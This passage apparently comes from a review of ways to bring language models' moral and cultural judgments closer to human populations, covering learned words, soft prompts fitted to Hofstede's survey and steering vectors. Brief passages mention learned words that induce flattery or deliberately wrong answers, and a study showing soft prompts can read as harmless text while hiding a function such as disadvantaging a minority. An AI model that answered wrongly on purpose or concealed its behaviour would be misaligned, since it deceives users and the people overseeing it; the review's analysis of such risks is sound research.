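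Even a learned word that works as intended may not mean what people expect. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to make Gemma answer in a single sentence. When they asked the model for synonyms, it suggested "lack", among other words. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. "Lack" also shortened replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, since people wouldn't connect "lack" with brevity.

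A tuned "deontology" might similarly work as an instruction to be more lenient, unconnected to rules or duties. Leniency would also improve agreement on other theories, because their consensus judgments overlap. In the five-model group, the correlation between deontology and utilitarianism was about 0.55, the lowest of any pair, and between justice and virtue it was about 0.83. A simple check would be to put the tuned word for deontology into a question about utilitarianism. If agreement improved there too, the tuning probably taught the model little about deontology in particular.

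Hewitt and colleagues developed methods that offer another check. They asked Gemma to describe what each learned word meant, then replaced the word with the description and tested whether the model behaved the same way. Across seven concepts, including flattery, refusal and deliberately wrong answers, the learned words closed 92 per cent of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples, and the descriptions closed 83 per cent. Someone could ask the tuned Llama model to define its new "deontology" and see whether the definition mentions duties.

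### Later work on learned words

Hewitt and colleagues provide better evidence than Yuan and colleagues that tuning a word can change what a model writes. They trained on the text of the answers, with no added output layer, and tested each word on 100 questions not used in its training. Most of the learned words closed nearly all of the gap, although the one for longer answers closed only 36 per cent. But these concepts concern the style or quality of an answer, such as whether it flatters the user, whereas matching a target distribution of moral judgments requires the model to give each of thousands of dilemmas a different probability.

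*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), the position paper that introduced this approach to new words, points out that the model's output is guaranteed to stay identical when the prompt doesn't contain the new token. The same guarantee holds for the tuned moral terms if the original tokens remain in the vocabulary. It doesn't cover prompts that use the new token in other contexts, such as a legal question or an essay on Kant. Yuan and colleagues assume that their tokens have no harmful side effects and call for tests on other tasks and theories.

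Learned words may also compare well with changing the model's weights. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found that learned words outperformed low-rank adaptation, which trains small add-on matrices, when both used the same data and training settings. However, those settings may suit one method better than the other. In *Constructing Your Model's Value Distinction*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2025) tune "anchor words" to align a model's values, and report that this works effectively with less computation than methods that train the model.

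Training on definitions would better test whether Llama 2 13B misunderstood deontology. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains one new embedding on a collection of definitions while the rest of the model stays frozen. The method replaces each mention of the concept with the new token and adjusts its embedding so that the model predicts the text of the definitions better. Training a deontology token this way would involve no verdicts on Reddit dilemmas. If the token still brought the model closer to the consensus, it would be more plausible that the model originally disagreed because it misunderstood the theory.

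Nobody appears to have tried this with moral theories or published a replication of the original experiment. The evidence on tuning moral terms towards a consensus therefore comes from two Llama 2 models, one of which got worse.

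## Can a learned prompt match a survey profile?

A learned prompt can bring a model's answers closer to a national survey profile, but it may capture the scoring of one questionnaire rather than the country's values. In experiments by Masoud and colleagues, ten learned vectors placed before each question roughly halved the average error on the survey they were fitted to. On a second survey, the vectors did about as well overall as two written sentences about the country.

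### Six scores at the end of a survey

The target is a country's published profile on Hofstede's questionnaire. The profile has six scores: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. The countries are Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India.

The error is the average absolute difference between the model's six scores and the country's, calculated from the model's written answers to the whole survey. This calculation provides no gradient, so Masoud and colleagues used differential evolution, which does not need one.

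### A population of seven prompts

Masoud and colleagues used differential evolution with a population, or set of candidates, of seven soft prompts, each with ten vectors. They started the prompts from the embeddings of seven words: "answer", "China", "culture", "individualistic", "values", "solution" and "collectivistic". They don't say whether they kept "China" when the target was another country.

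Each generation has four steps.

1. **Scoring.** Put each candidate before a fixed instruction and every survey question, collect the answers, and calculate the error on the six scores.
2. **Mutation.** For each candidate x, pick two others at random, b and c, and compute a mutant v = x + β(x_best − x + b − c), where x_best is the best candidate so far. With β = 0.9, this moves x nine-tenths of the way to the best prompt and adds a step that depends on how much b and c differ.
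3. **Recombination.** Build a trial prompt by taking each number from v with probability 0.9, and otherwise from x.
4. **Selection.** Replace x with the trial prompt only if the trial has a lower error.

Suppose one of the numbers is 0.010 in x, 0.020 in the best prompt, 0.005 in b and −0.003 in c. The mutant's number is 0.010 + 0.9 × 0.018 = 0.0262, and the trial prompt gets either 0.0262 or the old 0.010. The software keeps every number within about ±0.028, which is three standard deviations of the values in the model's token embeddings.

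The search ran for at most 50 generations, so it scored about 350 candidates and collected about 8,400 answers. An average run took 24 hours on one data-centre GPU.

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ten vectors contain 40,960 numbers but have to fit only six scores. Many different prompts must therefore give the same scores, and a good fit doesn't show that a prompt has captured anything else about the country. But 350 attempts explore very little of a space that large. Apart from the limit on size, the method builds each new number from the values the seven prompts already have in that position, so it mostly blends and exaggerates its starting words. Masoud and colleagues therefore claim only that the search often improves the scores, not that it finds the best prompt.

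A larger population may help. In 15 extra runs for China with randomly chosen settings, the average error was 17.2 with thirty candidates and 22.4 with five to twenty. The other settings varied too, and each configuration ran only once, so the comparison is weak. Longer prompts did not help. The error was 15.34 with ten vectors and 17.90 with a hundred.

### How close the scores came

The table gives the error on Hofstede's six scores. The first figure is for a model told to answer as a person from the country, and the second is for the same model with the learned prompt.

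| Model | Saudi Arabia | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.33 → 13.91 | 21.94 → 2.86 | 28.32 → 15.34 | 28.32 → 15.34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.13 → 7.74 | 22.98 → 12.77 | 27.90 → 13.55 | 25.33 → 11.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.83 → 8.93 | 17.99 → 9.06 | 26.24 → 12.61 | 11.55 → 15.72 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 1.5B | 18.07 → 10.18 | 20.07 → 15.73 | 27.07 → 14.13 | 11.55 → 8.00 |

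The error fell in 15 of 16 cases, and the average error dropped from 23.0 to 11.7. One of the 15 is doubtful, because Llama 3.1 8B has identical figures for China and India. Its scores on CulturalBench, a test of factual knowledge about cultures, are also identical for the two countries. After tuning, the other three models' CulturalBench scores for India all correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 46. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 49.15 per cent doesn't, but it matches 29 out of 59, and the results for China fit a total of 59 questions. Someone probably copied the figures for China into the row for India.

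The starting errors also need careful interpretation, because the software recorded any reply it couldn't parse as a 3. A model that ignored the required format would therefore look like a respondent with no views. Each of Hofstede's formulas would give it only the constant, since the differences between identical answers are zero.

The Mistral and DeepSeek models seem to have given flat answers when Masoud and colleagues tested them with two written sentences about each country. Their errors matched to within 0.01 in each of the four countries (16.83, 17.99, 26.24 and 11.80), and two unrelated models would hardly agree so closely otherwise. If these are the errors of a flat respondent, its average error is 18.2, which is better than the 23.0 of the models playing a citizen. The learned prompts still do better, at 11.7, but part of their apparent gain comes from a poor starting point.

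Flat answers would also explain the one exception, Mistral on India. India's profile is apparently close to the one that flat answers produce, so Mistral started with an error of only 11.55 without necessarily expressing any Indian values. The selection step never replaces a soft prompt with a worse one, but the untuned model was not among the candidates, so the search could still end with an error above 11.55.

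### A second survey

Masoud and colleagues tested whether the prompts captured more than Hofstede's scores by giving the models questions that the search had not used. The questions came from the World Values Survey, a recurring international survey. They compared the models' answers with each country's published results on four measures: traditional versus secular-rational values, survival versus self-expression values, and two broader indices of secular and emancipative values.

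A rival method used sentences written by GPT-4. For China, for example, one sentence said that people often put group harmony above individual needs, and the other said that respect for elders and authority is deeply ingrained.

The table averages the errors over the four countries. It also gives Kendall's τ, which measures how well a model orders the countries. τ is 1 if every pair of countries is in the correct order and −1 if every pair is reversed.

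| Model | Error: role only | Written sentences | Learned prompt | τ: role only | Written sentences | Learned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 | −0.17 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.9 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.5 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 8.5 | 7.3 | 5.2 | −0.57 | −0.33 | 0.38 |

The written sentences had a lower error than the learned prompt in 9 of 16 cases, including all four for Saudi Arabia and seven of the eight for the Llama models. The two methods' overall average errors are almost equal, at 5.1 and 5.0.

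For the two Llama models together, the learned prompts cut the error on Hofstede's survey from 27.3 to 11.6, while the error on the World Values Survey stayed at 5.7. The prompts apparently fitted the first questionnaire without changing much of what the second one measures. Mistral and DeepSeek improved on both surveys, but their original answers may have been flat or unreadable, in which case a prompt that only got them to answer properly could have reduced both errors.

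The errors on the second survey are hard to interpret because they are so large. The published values are standardised, so most countries should lie within two or three points of zero, yet the errors for individual countries range from 2.4 to 9.9. The models' results may not be on the same scale as the published values. If so, a lower error could reflect smaller raw totals rather than answers closer to the country's.

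Rank correlation avoids this problem, since it ignores scale. Masoud and colleagues write that the learned prompts had a higher τ than the written sentences in 12 of 16 cases. But each τ already covers all four countries, so the 16 cases are four models counted four times each, and the learned prompts had a higher τ for three of the four. Four countries form only six pairs, so swapping one pair changes τ by 0.33 on any one dimension. Masoud and colleagues call these values indicative.

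The learned prompts had mixed effects on factual accuracy. DeepSeek's CulturalBench accuracy rose by 10 to 29 percentage points for each country, though it stayed below 50 per cent. Since the weights were frozen, the prompt probably helped the model use what it already knew or answer in the expected form. With the copied row excluded, the other models' accuracy fell in 6 of 11 cases and rose in 3. The largest fall, from 64.71 to 47.06 per cent for Mistral on Saudi Arabia, looks like a difference of three questions out of 17.

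### What model judges preferred

A survey answer is a single digit, so Masoud and colleagues also compared longer replies. For each country, the models answered 30 prompts with and without the learned vectors. Ten prompts asked about identity, ten offered a forced choice and ten described a situation. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1) decided by majority vote which reply was more culturally appropriate. They were not told which reply used the learned vectors.

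The tuned replies won more often than the untuned ones in 13 of 16 cases, but a closer fit to the six survey scores did not always go with better results from the judges. The tuned replies did best with Mistral on India, winning 76.7 per cent of the comparisons, yet this was the only case in which the survey error rose. One of the extra runs for China had the best survey fit of the 15, with an error of 12.49, but its judge score (the percentage of wins plus half the ties) was 10 out of 100, while the other runs scored between 62 and 80.

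The judges' preferences are also not those of people in the four countries, who did not rate the replies. A judge trained mostly on English text might reward a familiar picture of a culture, despite instructions to avoid stereotypes. When the model tuned for Saudi Arabia was asked who it was, its reply was that it was a devout Muslim born in Mecca and a direct descendant of the Prophet Muhammad.

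Other sample replies don't match the profiles. Asked whether it preferred restraint or indulgence, the model tuned for the United States chose restraint and the one tuned for China chose indulgence, the reverse of Hofstede's scores for the two countries. The model tuned for India chose option 1 in both orders, so its answer changed from individualistic to collectivistic, though Masoud and colleagues present the samples as evidence of consistency when the options are swapped. Huang found similar preferences for a position or a label in much newer models.

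A model's decisions would be a stronger test of a learned prompt than its self-descriptions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) has models assess job applicants whose cover letters express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. A learned prompt that really made a model more collectivist should change which applicants the model prefers.

### Why no question could be held out

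Masoud and colleagues could not hold out any of Hofstede's questions for testing, because each of the six formulas requires the answers to four of them. The errors in the first table are therefore training errors.

They could, however, have fitted a prompt to five scores and tested it on the sixth, because each of the 24 questions appears in only one score's formula. If the prompt made the model answer more like people in India generally, the sixth score should also move closer to India's. If only the five fitted scores improved, the prompt would just have fit their formulas. Holding out each score in turn would take six runs per model and country.

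When each statement has its own target, researchers can hold some statements out of training and use them for testing. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) trains models lightly on survey items built from 594 descriptions of ten human values, tests them on held-out items, and checks whether their behaviour also changes outside the survey.

### One respondent in place of a country

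Hofstede's scores describe groups. According to *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), he recommends 50 completed surveys per population, and *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports that his manual sets a minimum of 20. Both studies ran each model repeatedly to reach those numbers, but Masoud and colleagues used a single set of answers.

A single respondent can't even reach every score. The formula for individualism is

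35 × (m4 − m1) + 35 × (m9 − m6) + C

and with whole-number answers it can take only values that are 35 points apart. The closest one may be up to 17.5 points from the country's score, which by itself would add 2.9 to the average error over the six. With 20 respondents, the means change in steps of a twentieth, and the possible scores are 1.75 points apart.

The method fits only a country's average. An operator who used the prompt for India to simulate a thousand Indians would get the same answers a thousand times. Turning the randomness back on would vary the answers somewhat, but nothing in the objective would make that variation resemble the variation among people in India.

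Prompting with nationality has a similar weakness. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) places 2,000 simulated respondents per prompt on a map of cultural values, and many of them fall on the same points. To correct this, it averages the answer probabilities over many personas with different values. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) targets the distribution of a group's answers directly, but it retrains the model's weights.

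### Soft prompts trained with a gradient

Nobody appears to have published a soft prompt trained by gradient descent on a survey of values or opinions. In the closest case, *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) taught models to score customer-service chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, as human annotators had. They used 32 learned vectors, 9,615 training examples and 1,941 separate test examples.

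Each example had its own target, the rounded average of three people's ratings, so the optimisation could minimise the cross-entropy of the correct digit and get a gradient from every example. The researchers measured agreement with people using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement.

Agreement with the annotators rose in all 12 combinations of four models and three kinds of rating. For the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, α on toxicity rose from −0.75 to 0.74. Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with the annotators more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three ratings. These figures come from whichever of two starting points did better on the test set, which inflates them slightly, but the gains mostly persisted when the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds.

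Much of the gain probably came from the models using the rating scale properly. Before tuning, the Qwen models put most replies into one or two categories, and Llama 3.1 8B partly reversed the toxicity scale. Just reversing Llama's scores raised its α from −0.54 to 0.39. Giving the models the longer instructions written for the human annotators also greatly improved agreement on toxicity, raising Qwen 3.5 9B's α from −0.40 to 0.76, but the learned prompts did better.

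Janusko and colleagues also put random, untrained vectors before the prompt. These sometimes improved a badly miscalibrated model, apparently by disrupting its tendency to give the same score, but the trained vectors did better in nearly every case. The survey experiment has no similar control. Reporting the error of the seven starting prompts would show how much of the improvement came from the search and how much from inserting any vectors at all.

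The toxicity prompts partly generalized to ToxiGen, a separate set of isolated statements with human toxicity ratings. Every model improved on this set, and Qwen 3.5 9B had the highest α, at 0.62. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.41, compared with about 0.75 on the customer-service replies.

This method could be applied to moral dilemmas, but to reproduce disagreement it would have to train on the share of people who chose each digit instead of the rounded average.

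### Can anyone read a learned prompt?

An operator who installs a learned prompt "for India" may want to know what it means in words. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that replacing each learned vector with the token whose embedding is closest, then reading the result, can be thoroughly misleading.

They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 models with frozen weights on five classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic. They added a penalty to the usual loss, based on the distance between the learned vectors and the embeddings of a chosen text. The 62 texts were unrelated to the tasks and included instructions for other tasks, random sentences and a line of computer code.

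The resulting prompts usually read almost exactly like the chosen text, with a word overlap of at least 94 per cent on four of the five tasks. They also still worked for the tasks they were trained on. Accuracy on classifying film reviews as positive or negative was 91.9 per cent, compared with 92.4 per cent without the penalty. Prompts trained to read like a correct description of the task did no better than prompts that read like irrelevant text.

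Part of the explanation is that every token has a region of vectors closer to it than to any other token, and a deep network can respond very differently to two points in the same region. The loss of accuracy also shrank with model size, from 1.2 per cent in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2 per cent in the largest. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a supplier could hide what a prompt does, for instance by providing one for ranking job applicants that reads like a harmless instruction but disadvantages a minority.

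They built these prompts to be misleading, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary learned prompts read as harmless text. More often, their nearest tokens are what *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) calls "inscrutable gibberish", and the paper reports that feeding those tokens back to the model as text removes the gain.

Translating the learned survey prompts into their nearest words might give a plausible reading that means little. The prompts began as words such as "culture" and "collectivistic", and the search kept their embedding values in a narrow range, so some of those words might still be the nearest ones at the end. The same caution applies to the "deontology" tokens that Yuan and colleagues retrained.

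Newer methods use a model to put the prompt into words. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) introduced InSPEcT, which copies the model's internal representations of a soft prompt into a second run in which the model is asked to describe the task. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) made soft prompts for hundreds of language tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, paired each with a written description, and trained a copy of the same model to produce the description from the vectors.

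One test of whether the translations were informative was to use them as ordinary prompts on tasks the translator had not seen. The translations kept about 32 per cent of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13 per cent for InSPEcT's descriptions. About 84 per cent of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt. Some failed completely. For example, the translator described a prompt for rating films on a five-point scale as one for recognising invitations and retweets.

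Even a perfect translation of this kind would leave out most of what matters. The original written instructions did only somewhat better than the translations, so most of a soft prompt's advantage does not come from the description of the task. Kongsomjit and colleagues note that their translator can recover what the task is but not how the prompt solves it. For a national prompt, a description such as "answer survey questions as a citizen of India" would be accurate but nearly useless to an auditor, who would want to know which values the prompt raises or lowers, and by how much.

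The released translator works with Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models in the survey experiment, so someone could try it on that experiment's prompts. However, it learned from prompts that were twice as long and had been trained using gradients. An operator who needs to inspect a prompt can also use written text instead of vectors. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) optimises written prompts against a cultural map based on ten survey questions, using DSPy, a tool that revises prompts automatically. Wording gives the optimiser less freedom than vectors do, but people from the country concerned can read the result and object to it.

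## Can a model's hidden states be moved toward human moral values?

Adding a vector to a model's hidden states can raise or lower its scores on a moral questionnaire, and a system that combines several such vectors has brought models' answer distributions closer to people's. But each vector may not control the value it is named after. In one comparison, vectors built for two rival moral theories had almost the same effect.

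### Building a vector and adding it

To build a steering vector for loyalty, a researcher can write pairs of texts about the same situations, one expressing loyalty and the other opposing it. The model reads each text, and the researcher records the hidden state at one layer, often for the last token. Subtracting the second state from the first in each pair and averaging the differences gives a vector v. When the model later answers a question, the software adds v to the hidden state h at that layer:

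h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the differences for two pairs are (2, −1) and (2, 0), their average is (2, −0.5). With a strength of 0.5, a hidden state of (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.75).

Earlier experiments tuned soft prompts and retrained words by minimising the distance to a target distribution. A vector built from contrasting texts is made without a target, so the researcher has to choose a suitable layer and strength, or combine several vectors, to bring the model closer to a population's moral judgments.

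### What one strength can correct

Suppose the software adds v at the last layer. The model's score for a word is the product of the hidden state and that word's weights, w·h, so the gap between the scores for "acceptable" and "unacceptable" changes by

α(w_acceptable − w_unacceptable)·v

This expression doesn't depend on the dilemma, so the vector changes the log-odds of "acceptable" by the same amount for every dilemma, if we ignore the rescaling that many models apply before the output.

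In this invented example, model X's approval is too low on every dilemma. Model Y's approval is also too low on average, but it is too high on the third dilemma.

| | People | X | X, steered | Y | Y, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma 1 | 73% | 50% | 73% | 27% | 42% |
| Dilemma 2 | 50% | 27% | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Dilemma 3 | 27% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 66% |
| Average approval | 50% | 30% | 50% | 35% | 50% |
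| Average gap | – | 20 points | 0 | 31 points | 26 points |

Adding 1 to the log-odds corrects all three of X's errors. Correcting Y's errors requires changes of +2, +1 and −1, so no single strength can correct all three. Adding about 0.67 makes Y's average approval exactly right, but it increases the error on the third dilemma and hardly shrinks the average gap.

A vector added at an earlier layer passes through further computation, so its effect can differ between dilemmas. But the researcher can still adjust only one number, and the vector and the model determine the pattern of effects.

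A second vector makes more changes possible if its pattern of effects differs from the first's. Suppose one vector changes the log-odds of the three dilemmas by +1, +1 and 0, and another changes them by +1, 0 and −1. Adding both gives +2, +1 and −1, which is the change needed for Y. If the two vectors had the same effects, combining them would be no better than strengthening one.

Another way to combine vectors is to run the model once with each and average the answers. Suppose six runs each use a vector for a different value, and the probability of "acceptable" is 0.9 in four of them and 0.1 in two. The average is 0.63, so a model that is confident in every run can still produce a divided distribution. But the average can't fall outside the range of the six probabilities, so if all six were wrong in the same direction, averaging would not correct them.

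### VISPA: steering towards one value at a time

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses this second approach. Its pool of 31 values includes the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, moral theories such as deontology and Confucianism, and concepts such as karma and honour. The system answers a question in four steps.

1. **Selection.** A separate language model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, scores how relevant each value is to the question. The system keeps the top six.
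2. **Calibration.** For each value, the system works out how strongly to steer, as described below.
3. **Steered comments.** An open-weight model, usually Llama 3 8B, writes six comments on the question, each steered towards one value.
4. **Combination.** A main model uses the comments, and the system combines the resulting answer distributions into one.

For the question of whether to destroy an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer, the selected values were benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. The dataset listed protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law, so the selection left out some considerations against the act.

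The main model only reads text, so it can be a closed one such as ChatGPT. Only the model that writes the comments has to be open, because the method needs access to its internals.

Calibration depends on a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a hidden state whether the text expresses the value:

P = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ converts log-odds to a probability, and w and b are learned from the contrasting texts. The steering direction is w divided by its length, ‖w‖. The system uses the smallest strength ε that raises the probe's estimate to a threshold P₀. Since steering by ε adds ε‖w‖ to the log-odds, the solution is

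ε = [ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − (w·h + b)] / ‖w‖

when the estimate is below the threshold, and zero otherwise. With a threshold of 0.9 and ‖w‖ = 2, a hidden state that the probe puts at 0.2 needs a strength of 1.79, and one that it puts at 0.8 needs only 0.41. The strength therefore varies from one question to the next, although the direction doesn't.

The match with people is a by-product of giving the model several perspectives. None of these steps uses the population's answers to the questions, so the system can't overfit to them, but nothing corrects any remaining error either.

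### Does it match people's distributions?

Zheng and colleagues tested the system on health-related questions from two datasets. GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions from many countries, and MoralChoice contains moral scenarios with two possible actions, for which they describe the reference as human moral choices. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance, where 0 is a perfect match. These are averages over seven main models, calculated from their results:

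| Method | GlobalOpinionQA | MoralChoice |
|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Main model picks a single comment | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| ModPlural: a pool of models trained on different communities | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Ethos: one model prompted with different personas | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| VISPA, steering Llama 2 7B | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| VISPA, steering Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.20 |

VISPA clearly improves on the main model alone, but on GlobalOpinionQA it performs about as well as Ethos, which only changes the wording of the prompt. With Llama 3 8B as the steered model, VISPA had the lower distance for three of the seven main models and Ethos for the other four. On MoralChoice, ModPlural comes closest to VISPA, and its result lies outside VISPA's 95 per cent confidence interval for only two of the seven main models. The baseline results come from earlier papers, though these used the same models,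 data and evaluation procedure.

The remaining distance of 0.25 is large. If a population splits 60 to 40 on a question with two answers, a model at that distance is off by roughly 30 to 35 percentage points, depending on the base of the logarithm.

VISPA's results with newer main models are mixed. On GlobalOpinionQA, where a lower distance is better, Qwen3 8B had a distance of 0.26 with VISPA and 0.29 with ModPlural, the next best method. Gemma 3 12B had a distance of 0.33 with VISPA and 0.26 with Ethos.

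One experiment replaced the six selected values with six random ones. Averaged over both datasets and the six open main models, the distance was 0.34 for the main model alone, 0.27 with random values and 0.23 with selected values, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on choosing relevant values. Some of it may come from averaging several answers, which also helped Russo and colleagues when they pooled different models' verdicts on Reddit dilemmas. Averaging six unsteered comments would show how much the steering adds. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the value vectors with random vectors, the main models' replies covered far fewer of the relevant values. However, they report this test only for written replies that present several perspectives, not for answer distributions.

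Calibrating the strength also seems to matter. The average distance on GlobalOpinionQA was about 0.33 with a fixed strength and 0.25 with a calibrated one. The two fixed-strength versions also calculated their directions differently from the calibrated version, so the strength may not account for the whole difference.

The system selects a few of the 31 values far more often than the rest. In the questions with a target distribution, truthfulness was among the top six values 89 per cent of the time, commonsense morality 76 per cent and fairness 74 per cent. Karma appeared in 0.2 per cent of selections, face and spirituality appeared in 0.03 per cent each, and Ubuntu, a southern African ethic of shared humanity, was never selected. A value that the system never selects can't represent the people who hold it, which is a particular weakness on a survey of global opinion.

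### From short scenarios to questionnaires

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector built from one kind of text also changes a model's answers to other kinds of question. They used 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them trained to follow instructions. They relied on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

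They built each vector from about 200 one-sentence scenarios, some from an existing set and the rest written by GPT-5 mini. In one care scenario, a girl laughs at another student for forgetting her lines in a school play. The care vector is the average hidden state for care scenarios minus the average for breaches of social convention, so it should represent what makes an act a violation of care rather than merely odd or rude.

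They then asked the models to complete the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and calculated each answer from the probabilities of the five possible ratings. They limited the steering strength to 20 per cent of the typical length of a hidden state. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the steered foundation rose and fell almost in proportion to the steering strength.

That count makes the results look somewhat better than they are, because for each combination the researchers searched every layer for the one with the strongest response on this same questionnaire. The effects also varied greatly in size. The instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B had an average slope of 1.42, which means a change of about 0.28 points at maximum strength if the scores are average ratings from 1 to 5. For Mistral 7B without instruction training, the change would be less than 0.03 points.

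Steering reduced general ability only slightly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, none of the 11 models tested lost more than 2.25 percentage points within this range of strengths. At twice the maximum strength, the largest loss was 5.2 points.

Yu and colleagues also broke the vectors down with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features that are easier to interpret. One feature for care responded to descriptions of extreme suffering. Steering with the ten features closest to a vector had a stronger effect than steering with the vector itself in 17 of 20 comparisons. However, it lowered the MMLU score of the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B by about 3.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the vector.

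A harder test was whether the effect carried over to other measures. Yu and colleagues built a vector from the difference between the care and authority scenarios, used the layer that had worked best on the first questionnaire, and gave the models Schwartz's questionnaire on basic values. Pushing the models towards care should raise their scores for benevolence and universalism and lower those for tradition and conformity. Scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases (76 per cent).

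The 84 cases are not independent, though, because two of the six outcomes combine others. One is the average of benevolence and universalism, so it has the right sign whenever both of those do. Some of the changes counted as correct are close to zero. The prediction that pushing towards care would make a model describe itself as more liberal held in only 4 of 14 models.

These experiments show that a vector derived from short scenarios can change a model's answers on a questionnaire with a different format. Yu and colleagues didn't compare the steered scores with anyone's answers, so the experiments don't show that the models moved closer to people.

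### Norwegian respondents as the target

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, compared steered models with a human population. They gave six open-weight models an older version of the same questionnaire, in Norwegian, and compared the results with those of 1,282 Norwegian respondents. Two of the questions are attention checks with obvious answers, and only Gemma 4, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 8B passed them as reliably as people did. The other three models had average scores close to people's, but mostly because their answers varied little from question to question.

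Each steering vector comes from a single pair of sentences and is added at layer 15 with a strength of 5. The table gives the results for Gemma 4. Each score runs from 6 to 36. The last column is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the Norwegian average, which gives less weight to differences in directions where people vary a lot.

| Steering of Gemma 4 | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Distance |
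|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
| Towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
| Towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |
| Towards care and fairness | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 | 8.34 |
| Towards loyalty, authority and purity | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 | 8.65 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

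The vectors' effects did not match their names. The loyalty vector raised authority and purity even more than loyalty, and the vector for care and fairness lowered both of those scores and raised the other three. Judged only by distance from Norwegians' scores, steering towards betrayal would count as a success. It gave the closest match, apparently because it lowered the model's very high scores for care and fairness.

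On the two Qwen models, the vectors mostly erased the differences between the foundations' scores. With the loyalty vector, all five scores were within 0.13 points of one another. With the two broader vectors, Qwen3 14B's scores fell almost to the bottom of the scale, and its distance rose from 9.0 to 31.5 and 38.4.

A written prompt worked better. It described the respondent as a randomly selected adult from a Nordic welfare state with a moderate moral outlook typical of Norway, and gave no information about the survey results. It reduced the distance from 3.65 to 2.05 for Gemma 4 and from 6.26 to 2.37 for Qwen3 14B, averaged over two orders of the answer scale. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, which use only one order. The word "moderate" may have helped, since both models had rated care and fairness much higher than Norwegians do.

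Because the distance uses the covariance of the respondents' own scores, the respondents' average distance is 5, the number of foundations. Gemma 4, at 3.65, was therefore closer to the Norwegian average than a typical Norwegian is. Reducing its distance to 2.05 moved its scores closer to that average but no closer to matching the spread of views in the population.

Andersen and Dichas acknowledge that their steering set-up was minimal. They chose the steering strength using one of the models that failed the attention checks, and didn't search for a better layer. Yu and colleagues used hundreds of scenarios, chose the best layer and scaled the strength to each model, which probably explains much of the difference in results. But they report only how each vector changed the score for its own foundation, so it's unclear whether a vector for loyalty also raises the scores for authority and purity.

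### Kant's vector and Bentham's vector

Xu and Sun (2026) try to answer this question in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They chose Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the welfare it produces. A Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend, but the Kantian would say that deception treats a person merely as a means, while the utilitarian would say that the lie would reduce overall welfare.

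Researchers usually test a steering vector by comparing it with no steering or with a random vector. Neither comparison can show which part of the vector causes the effect. A vector built by subtracting a neutral instruction from "apply Kantian deontology" contains at least two parts: a request to apply some moral framework and the choice of Kant's. If the request alone makes the replies more philosophical, the Kantian score may rise and make the vector look successful.

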